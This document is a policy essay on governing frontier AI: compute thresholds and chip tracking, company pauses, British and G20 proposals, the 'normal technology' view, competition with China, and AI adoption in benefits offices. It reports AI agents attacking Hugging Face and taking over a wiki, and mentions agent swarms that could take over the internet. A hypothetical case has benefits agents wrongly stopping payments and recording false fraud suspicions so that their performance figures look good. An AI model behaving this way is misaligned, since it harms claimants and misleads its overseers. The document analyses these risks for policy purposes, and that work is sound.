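A third group expects companies to fund whatever safety research they need. Companies do fund a good deal of it, and they have reason to, since a developer whose agents keep breaking into other firms will lose customers and end up in court. They also support public research. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it. But these credits are for protection against misuse, and the offer does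 not require either company to find faults in its own systems.

Before July, OpenAI had the staff and an obvious motive to look into its agents' messages, but it still let the test continue after an alert. It also did not disclose the takeover of the German wiki. A company will fix a fault that embarrasses it, but it has less reason to publish the fix or to look for faults that would mainly hurt other people. Public money can pay for that search, but it can't make a company act on the findings. Rules that make further training depend on safety results are meant to do that.

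The newest objection is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves, so governments should wait. Burnham told Parliament that AI which builds better models without human help had "come a lot closer in recent months". If machines could do safety research cheaply, a dollar spent in 2029 might achieve far more than one spent today. But the same machines would also speed up capabilities research, so the danger might arrive sooner. In Jones's model, cutting the time before the risk arrives from 20 years to five raises the best yearly budget from 10.2% to 16.9% of GDP. The problem with his costs affects these exact figures, but a shorter deadline still leaves fewer years for the work.

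People would also have to check the work of automated researchers. The METR and Redwood investigators already had doubts about the model that summarised transcripts for them, and there would be more reason to doubt an automated researcher that studied whether systems like itself hide their aims. Governments that expect to rely on automated researchers therefore need people who can tell good safety research from bad, and training them takes years.

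## Compute governance and limits on AI development

Before a government can make further training depend on safety results, it has to know who is training what. A researcher can carry ideas and code out of a laboratory on a memory stick, but nobody can hide a warehouse of computers that way, so many proposals for limiting AI begin with the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the case on which much later work on compute governance builds. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

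Proponents of compute governance give four reasons for starting with chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can find the buildings. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Finally, very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

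In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues warn that careless rules could invade people's privacy and give too much power to whoever allocates the chips. They would exempt ordinary users of computing from the rules.

### Reporting thresholds

The mildest form of compute governance requires developers to tell the government when a training run exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. President Biden set a threshold of 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold later that year, and its law also counts the computation used to refine a model after the main training run.

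You can estimate the total for a training run from two figures:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

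6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the Californian one.

Officials can also convert a compute threshold into a number of chips. The Nvidia chip that Meta used can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in a large run it averages roughly a third of that, or 3 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 3.3 million chip-days, for example 33,000 chips for 100 days. No developer does a run that large by accident, and the developer knows the figure before training starts, whereas results from any test of what the finished model can do come only afterward.

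### Why thresholds weaken

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A dangerous skill that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years if the eight-month trend continued, which is below even the European threshold. At the slow end of the range, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

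Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold every year, but they would have to question more and more developers, most of them harmless. If the compute needed for the same skill halved every eight months, it would fall to about 3 × 10²¹ operations after ten years. A hundred of Meta's 2024 chips could do that in a day.

Training-compute thresholds also don't count inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Developers can let a model reason at length or make many attempts before it replies, and this often improves the answer. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while a rival trains with 5 × 10²⁵ and gets equally good results by letting its model work ten times longer on each hard problem. Only the first company exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the rival does its extra computing after training, spread over thousands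 of customers' questions.

Inference also gives governments a new reason to care about chips. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and anyone who wanted to run a million would need a lot of hardware. Knowing who owns large numbers of chips may become more useful to officials as the size of a single training run becomes less informative.

### Tracking, inspection and caps

Chip tracking means knowing where chips are after they are sold. One method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The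 weak point is the secret key that signs the reply, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer from wherever the chip was supposed to be.

A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector would pick some chips at random and check whether their snapshots fit the training that the developer declared. If a share f of the chips is doing undeclared work, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

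1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips in a large data centre are being used to break the rules, inspecting 44 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only a hundredth are, inspectors need to check 459. These numbers barely depend on the data centre's size. But inspectors can't sample chips in a data centre they don't know exists, so inspection depends on tracking chips. Developers would also have to trust inspectors with material that would be valuable to competitors.

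A cap goes further than a threshold by forbidding any run above a certain size or limiting how many chips a company may connect. Caps become less effective over time for the same reasons as thresholds. In his essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore prefers to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An agency such as the American centre for AI standards and testing would set the levels, but he doesn't propose any figures.

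OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Suppose a model gave the next four words in a passage probabilities of 50%, 25%, 10% and 80%. Their product is 1%, and the fourth root of that, a kind of average, is about 32%. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or about 3.2, as if the model had been choosing each time between roughly three equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate it during training, so a rule could stop a run partway.

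According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore overlook gains made during inference, just as one based on training compute does. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI does propose combining perplexity with other tests.

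### Compute policy when planners assume control

Governments care about chips even when foresight assumes AI stays under control. They want enough for their own firms and universities, and they may want rivals to have fewer.

| Instrument | Purpose if control is in doubt | Purpose if planners assume control |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Find out whose safety tests to examine | Watch for misuse; measure the national industry |
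| Chip tracking | Find places where someone could train a dangerous model | Stop smuggling to rivals |
| Data-centre inspection | Check what a run is training | Prevent theft and power failures |
| Cap on training | Hold a run back until safeguards catch up | None |
| Public computing | Give independent testers access | Help domestic companies and scientists |

If a strategy assumes AI stays under control, a cap on compute has no purpose, and a ministry that sees compute as a source of growth will probably subsidise larger data centres instead. The other instruments remain under the same names, so a reader who checks only whether the strategy mentions compute governance won't notice that its purpose has changed.

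American lawmakers are negotiating whether to include three bills on chip exports in defence legislation that has to pass before the end of 2026. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports. That could catch smugglers, but it would reveal nothing about the domestic data centres of the American company whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that stricter controls would strengthen America's position if it ever wanted a treaty with China. They could also give a later safety agency a working tracking system, if Congress extended it to chips at home.

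### The parts of a development limit

A limit on AI development needs a trigger (the event or measurement that makes it apply), someone with the authority to impose it, a way for others to verify that the developer has obeyed, and a rule for when work may resume. Public debate is mostly about the trigger and the authority, but without a restart rule, a pause can end too early because the company loses patience, or never end because no official wants to be blamed for lifting it.

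Recent proposals for a waiting period concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models, though safety work may start at once. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

Suppose a company needs 180 days to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. These figures are invented and far more extreme than anything a laboratory has reported. The table shows the day each model may start work on its successor.

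| Model | No waiting period | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 194 | 270 |
| Fifth | 349 | 419 | 799 |
| Tenth | 360 | 500 | 1,260 |

Without a waiting period between models, each arrives sooner after the last, and no one could examine the ninth before the tenth appeared. A 14-day wait still allows up to 26 models a year, while a 90-day wait allows about four. The rule matters most when models arrive quickly, which is the case people fear most. It would hardly affect a developer that already needs a year per model.

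A developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, each too small to trigger it. The exemption for safety work creates a similar problem, because the company decides which research counts as safety work.

### What companies did in 2026

Companies have so far imposed most limits on AI development themselves. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

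By July the company had changed its tone, and both it and OpenAI supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown in risky jumps in capability. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The plan is meant to slow progress without halting it. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

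Also in September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. At the end of the month, the leading laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and no agency can enforce it.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that dozens of technical staff have switched to areas such as safety, with more than 100 to follow. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

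*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic also decides alone when its safeguards are good enough. But the article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its stock-market listing documents, where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check the training calendar.

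The delay set Anthropic back six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google kept going, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, makes the same complaint in *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

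OpenAI proposes two shared rules. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit would loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks the first rule is needed because a perfectly aligned system could still be beyond control if it were far beyond human understanding, so people might no longer be able to make the decisions even if the system behaved as intended. Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't name anyone to check compliance or set any penalty for breaking the rules.

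### From pause to law

The table compares Anthropic's delay with the law that Amodei wants and with the international agreement that the British government is seeking.

| | Anthropic's delay | Amodei's proposed law | Britain's proposed compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company finds its safeguards too weak for the next model | A model passes a capability level without matching safeguards | Open |
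| Authority | Anthropic | A government agency | National governments |
| Verification | Mostly the company's word | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Independent experts |
| Restart | When Anthropic is satisfied | When the agency accepts the safeguards | Open |

Amodei's law would let the agency block training, internal use or release, but companies would not need a licence to proceed. If a review took 120 days because the agency was short of staff, a company could carry on training unless somebody stopped it, whereas under a licensing system it would have to wait. The veto therefore protects companies from a slow agency, but protects the public less well than a licence would. Amodei compares his rules with those for aviation and medicines, although companies in those industries generally need approval before they sell a new product.

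American officials already have some power over released models. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reports that Mythos returned in a limited form after the company added safeguards. In that case it was clear who had authority, and there was something like a rule for restarting, but withdrawing a product does nothing to stop a system that misbehaves inside the developer's own network.

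David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the proposed law "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would put a small firm out of business. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But the exemption would leave the law without coverage of freely downloadable models of modest ability, the kind that escape their operators in the British scenario Open Frontier.

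Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can block models above a capability level until someone has a reliable way to measure it. This seems right, and it's a reason to keep compute thresholds for now as a crude trigger for closer inspection. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that nothing in Amodei's plan would keep the officials who hold a kill switch honest. Clear legal procedures, which Amodei does ask for, would help but couldn't rule out abuse.

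In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law modelled on Anthropic's practice could make an unsafe standard official.

### The British letter and the G20

On 29 November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They are "highly uncertain" but believe AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, quotes the letter as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring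 that a model consistently does what its developers intend. That statement comes close to directly contradicting the assumption that AI will stay under control.

Burnham published the letter the next day and told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs it in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage the risks, and the public should benefit. The AI Security Institute plans to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has endorsed the idea of a pact.

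None of the four safeguards limits AI development. They could make a limit easier to introduce, because a treaty that capped training would need independent checks and incident reports anyway. The checks may be hard to secure, though. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

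Leaders would sign the compact at a summit on 27–28 November 2027. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could become capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is one person's fear, but if it is right, the danger would arrive at least two months before the signing. Burnham concedes that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

### Prospects in the new Congress

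The United States has more influence over these companies than any other country. According to Wiblin, the November elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats, which he thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against the president.

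Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But he doubts that there are enough votes for rules strict enough to matter, and expects that only another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack would change this. In the meantime, he thinks Congress could pass popular measures such as whistleblower protection, put money for the American testing centre into bills the president can't easily veto, and question company staff under oath. He also wants people to draft good legislation now, so that it is ready after such a shock. This is sensible, because legislators who are angry and in a hurry are unlikely to think carefully about a restart rule.

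Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that no new law was passed in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

### AI as a normal technology

Some experts think people can keep AI under control without any of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did, and see it as a tool that people can and should continue to control.

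Their first argument is that AI will spread slowly enough to leave time to find faults while the stakes are low. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use it are separate steps, and the last is slow. Electric motors took about 40 years to reshape factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals, railways and other safety-critical users move more slowly still, because they want evidence first.

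Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. In their view, a very capable system can do only as much harm as its access allows, and people decide on that access, so control doesn't depend on perfectly aligned aims. Engineers already manage dangerous machines and unreliable software with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system as speculative, partly because no sensible firm would hand important functions to a system that hadn't proved itself on less important ones.

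Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI does harm. The knowledge needed to build powerful AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government that wanted to keep AI in few hands would need ever more intrusive surveillance. If it succeeded, a few companies would hold too much power, and one flaw in their models could hurt everyone. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover. They recommend better cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and research to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

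Compute thresholds become harder to enforce as AI training needs fewer chips. If a capability that now takes 33,000 chips and 100 days to train will in ten years take 100 chips and a day, inspectors cannot restrict it for long. Most supporters of limits accept this and want a few years' delay to improve safeguards. Whether the delay justifies intrusive inspections depends on how much researchers would learn in that time, which nobody can estimate well.

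The July attack partly supports them too. Ordinary precautions, such as proper isolation and a serious response to the first alert, might well have prevented it. But the argument about slow adoption didn't apply, because the harm came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, before any customer had to trust them. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly. Claude writes over 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, so the pace of adoption in AI laboratories may have little to do with the pace in hospitals. A defender could reply that writing code is only one part of research, and that experiments and computing time still limit its speed.

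Resilience works less well against some harms than others. A bank can recover from an outage, and Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. But Apollo Research defines strict loss of control as permanent, so society would have no chance to recover and learn from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for expecting control that a reader can weigh, unlike a foresight report that leaves the question out of its scenarios. They also recommend monitoring, restricted permissions and incident reports, which a plan that assumes control without saying so has no reason to fund. A ministry that found them convincing could drop caps and licences, but it should still pay for the controls that make their optimism reasonable.

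### Competition with China

Others accept that AI may be dangerous but still oppose limits because China might not slow down. In Scribner's simple version of the argument, the United States risks falling behind if it slows and China doesn't. Amodei agrees in part, and opposes stopping or pausing development because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. Suppose a law held up each new model by 90 days, companies released two generations a year, and none of the delay overlapped with other work. America would then fall back about six months a year and lose its lead in one or two years. Real losses would be smaller, since training and other research would continue during the wait.

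How strongly competition with China counts against limits on AI depends on whether control could be lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that coming second to China would do a country 20 units of harm and losing control of AI would do it 100. A slowdown that raises the chance of coming second by 15 percentage points adds 3 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if it also lowers the chance of losing control by more than 3 percentage points. Planners who assume that AI stays under control leave out that benefit, so they see every slowdown as a net loss, however little it raises the chance of coming second. A government that cites China as its reason for rejecting limits may therefore be assuming, without saying so, that AI will stay under control.

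The most practical reply from advocates of limits is that America could protect its lead by other means, which is why Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Better security would also help. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models, and if so, racing ahead mainly gives China a better model to steal. Anthropic spent part of its six weeks protecting its model against theft.

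The last reply is that China would also suffer from a loss of control, so it has a reason to agree on limits. The two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, which is far less than a treaty. Under an agreement, each side would need to check the other's compliance, most plausibly by counting chips. Export controls make counting harder in the long run because they push China to make its own chips, which American suppliers can't count.

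## Adoption and reskilling policies when control is in doubt

Governments are still debating whether to limit AI, but they already have policies to speed its adoption by firms and public services. These policies usually come with training for the workers they affect. According to Digital Watch's *Canada launches AI for All national strategy*, Canada wants to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and to offer young people up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements. The European Commission's *Preparing Europe’s Workforce for the Age of AI* announces an AI Skills Academy with courses for particular sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* notes that since August 2025 the US Labor Department has encouraged states to spend existing training funds on AI skills.

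Combining AI adoption with reskilling can be good policy if AI stays under control. If control fails, the money spent on training may be wasted, but the adoption can do damage.

### What the packages contain

In October 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines with 18 tasks for promoting employment as AI advances. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists all 18. In December an American task force published 19 recommendations for helping workers adapt. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, ran the task force with Nvidia, which sells AI chips and so profits from faster adoption. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* describes 17 measures from the task force's report. These may not match the 19 recommendations one for one. For contrast, the table below includes the ten priority actions that the OECD proposed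 in its general report on AI's risks and benefits.

Each measure counts once, under its main purpose. "Adoption" covers getting firms or public bodies to use AI, or steering where and how fast they do. "Skills" covers teaching people or certifying what they can do. "Income support" covers pay, social insurance, workers' rights and help with changing jobs. "Misuse" covers stopping people from doing harm with AI. "Control" covers making AI systems behave as intended or keeping people able to correct and stop them. Anything else, such as collecting labour statistics, is "other".

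| Main purpose | China's guidelines | US task force | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Skills | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Income support | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Control of AI | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 10 |

None of the 35 measures in the two jobs packages is mainly about controlling AI. The OECD's three measures are safety research, risk management throughout a system's life, and common standards to discourage companies from racing unsafely.

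Some of the sorting is debatable. China's task on workers' rights includes action against discrimination, fraudulent recruitment and privacy violations through algorithms, as Rai (2026) reports in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*. Moving that task to misuse would raise the misuse count from 0 to 1. The OECD's call for developers to disclose how they test their models could reasonably count as control instead of "other". But none of the 35 seems to fit under control.

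The counts also don't measure how much funding each policy has, and a government can address control of AI in a separate document. The counts matter most when officials treat a jobs package as the country's whole response to AI.

### A summary without the control question

Readers can miss the question of control even when the original report covers it. The Londonderry Chamber of Commerce, in Northern Ireland, wrote a guide to the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for local businesses. It lists the five futures as Incremental Progress, AI Everywhere, Concentrated Power, Fragmented World and Transformative AI. The report has no scenarios with these names, and Concentrated Power and Fragmented World turn single themes (market power and rival technology blocs) into whole futures.

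The chamber's list of uncertainties covers capability, access to models and computing power, regulation, public trust and adoption, and international cooperation. It leaves out whether AI will remain controllable, which is the first question the Government Office for Science asks under Security. In the Take-Off scenario, AI hides its goals. The chamber lists the risks of its nearest equivalent as labour market disruption, "security concerns and governance challenges".

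The chamber also understates job loss. It says the scenarios "consistently point towards changing job roles" rather than wholesale replacement, although AI displaces large proportions of cognitive workers in the Transformation Economy scenario and displacement is widespread in Take-Off.

The chamber advises firms to invest in AI literacy, retrain staff, build digital resilience (mainly cyber security, data governance and infrastructure) and plan for several futures. That is sensible advice for a small firm, which can do little about concealed goals in somebody else's model. But a reader who saw only this guide would think the government's foresight team had studied the future of AI and found that the main task was training. In fact, the team recommended no policies. We can't tell from one guide how often reports are misunderstood in this way.

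### Does retraining work?

Economists, AI experts and the general public often name retraining as the answer to job loss from AI, so its record matters even if control never fails. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises a review by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company, who combined 56 American studies that offered training places at random. On average, an offer raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, and cost about $13,000. The government recovers more than half of that through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall.

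Work Shift, a newsletter on education and jobs, gives slightly lower averages from the same review, of about two points and $800. By either set of figures, offering places to a million displaced workers would cost about $13 billion and bring about 20,000 to 30,000 more of them into work, assuming the programmes could grow that much without getting worse. Others would earn more in jobs they would have found anyway. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". Anthropic's own model extracted the results from the studies, which could have introduced errors. But an AI company would presumably prefer to report that displaced workers can easily retrain, so the conclusion doesn't look self-serving.

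A few programmes do much better. Sector programmes train people for one industry, with employers helping to decide what to teach, and some have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes large and lasting gains in several randomised trials. But attempts to copy these programmes have often failed, partly because building relationships with employers can take years. The successful ones also screen applicants intensively, which a programme for everyone who has lost a job can't do. They are not meant for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their old income.

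The American task force also wants special help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The United States has long offered similar help to workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but Equitable Growth (2026) finds that it failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. A version for AI might reach even fewer, because workers would have to show that AI was the cause, and an employer who cuts staff during a bad year can give several reasons.

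Two large studies of the federal training system test more directly whether training protects people from AI, and they seem to disagree. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, use more than 1.6 million training spells from 2012 to 2023 to compare trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI with similar workers who received only job-search help. The revised version puts the earnings gain at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, and attributes it mainly to moves into jobs less exposed to AI. The first version reported that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training, which weakens the case for teaching everyone to work with AI.

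Trainees in this study chose to train, so they may have been more motivated than the comparison group. That could partly explain why randomised trials found much smaller effects. The gains also came mostly in years when employers were short of workers. During mass displacement, more people would need training, but employers would have plenty of applicants, so training would probably help less.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examines over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the retraining system rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation and that many went back to their old field. But they measure exposure by how routine a job's tasks are, and AI can also do non-routine work, such as drafting a contract. They also look at participants in general, whereas Hyman and colleagues focus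 on workers from AI-exposed jobs. Both findings could therefore be right.

Short AI courses have the least evidence behind them. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026) describes American workers, many from disadvantaged backgrounds, who take online courses and bootcamps to get a start and find that these lead to short-term, low-wage work. Britain's plan to equip 10 million people with AI skills by 2030 relies heavily on free courses, and enrolment will be a poor measure of whether they protect the people who take them.

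### Agents in a benefits office

If control fails, a training programme has at worst wasted its budget, but an adoption programme may have given the failing systems their access. The headline adoption rate counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank whose agents move money. The British adoption scale is more relevant here because it also counts access and autonomy.

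The problem is likely to arise in public benefits. According to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*, half of the public employment services in its member countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers with vacancies. Rai reports that Chinese officials also want to use it to deliver employment-related benefits. A package to help people who have lost their jobs to AI could therefore put AI in charge of paying them.

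Suppose an agency pays 200,000 claimants and employs 500 caseworkers (all figures here are invented). AI agents could replace 450 of the caseworkers and save 2 million a month. The agents assess claims, stop payments that look fraudulent and record the reason. Their supplier trained them to clear cases quickly with few appeals. They learned, though nobody intended it, to close difficult cases by stopping payments to people who seldom appeal, such as those who are ill or speak the language badly. They wrongly stop payments to 4% of claimants and record a plausible suspicion of fraud in each file. Cases close on time and appeals are rare, so the agency's performance figures look excellent. The pattern comes to light only after six months, when a charity compares its clients' letters.

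By then 8,000 people have lost their income. The agency repays them, but the further harm, such as debts and evictions, comes to 5,000 per person, or 40 million in total. Rehiring and training caseworkers costs another 30 million. The agents saved 12 million in those six months, so the agency has done 58 million worse than if it had never used them.

The agency could instead start with 5% of the claims for six months, keep all its caseworkers, and expand only if it checks those claims carefully and finds nothing wrong. If the agents had the same fault, they would stop payments to 400 people, at a cost of 2 million. If they worked properly, the agency would lose six months of savings. The table compares the options over two years, in millions.

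| | Agents work as intended | Agents have the hidden habit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the caseworkers at once | +48 | −58 | 58 |
| Start with 5% of claims | +36 | −2 | 12 |
| Keep the caseworkers | 0 | 0 | 48 |

A scenario exercise that assumed AI stays under control would contain only the first column of results, where replacing the caseworkers at once carries no regret. Investment in agentic workflows could get onto the World Economic Forum's no-regret list this way. With both futures included, replacing the caseworkers at once has the largest regret of the three options, although never using agents comes fairly close.

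Replacing everyone at once would do better on average than a staged start if the agency thought the chance of a hidden fault was below about 18%. A three-month pilot would lower that threshold to about 10%, provided three months were long enough for the fault to show.

Six months is probably an optimistic guess for how long discovery takes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money from welfare recipients based on crude automated estimates of their income, ran from 2015 to 2019. The software did what officials wanted and they could have stopped it on any day, so this was not a loss of control, but it does suggest that complaints from poor people are a slow way to detect a problem.

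Stopping the agents would also be difficult, even though the agency has the power to do it. With only 50 caseworkers left, each would be responsible for 4,000 claimants instead of 400. Managers who knew about the fault might keep the agents running for weeks, because nobody would be paid if they switched them off. A crude rule, such as paying everyone the last amount a human caseworker approved, would let managers stop the agents at once, much as fixed pressures would for a water company, though some claimants would be overpaid.

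### Measures that help in both futures

The staged start is useful even if AI stays under control, since a pilot also reveals ordinary errors. But it catches only faults that appear on a small scale. In July, a message board connected about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, and a pilot with a dozen agents could hardly have revealed what they would do together. If the benefits agents misbehaved only after the agency had expanded their use and dismissed its caseworkers, the pilot would have made no difference. Expanding in several steps, with a new check at each, would help, and so would dismissing caseworkers later than the savings plan suggests.

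Chinese officials have already adopted some of these measures to protect jobs. The official text, reprinted in ifeng's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), calls for caution about the scope and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries. It encourages firms to set up a buffer period in which they warn affected workers early and help them move to other work. For certain projects that could eliminate many jobs, officials are to assess that risk as part of the approval review. The same assessment could also cover who would do the work if the AI system had to stop.

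The two purposes sometimes call for different policies, though. The State Council wants firms to use AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. That makes sense for employment, but those jobs also have the fewest people able to take over if a system fails. A project that displaces nobody, such as a new agent with access to an existing payment network, might never get an assessment.

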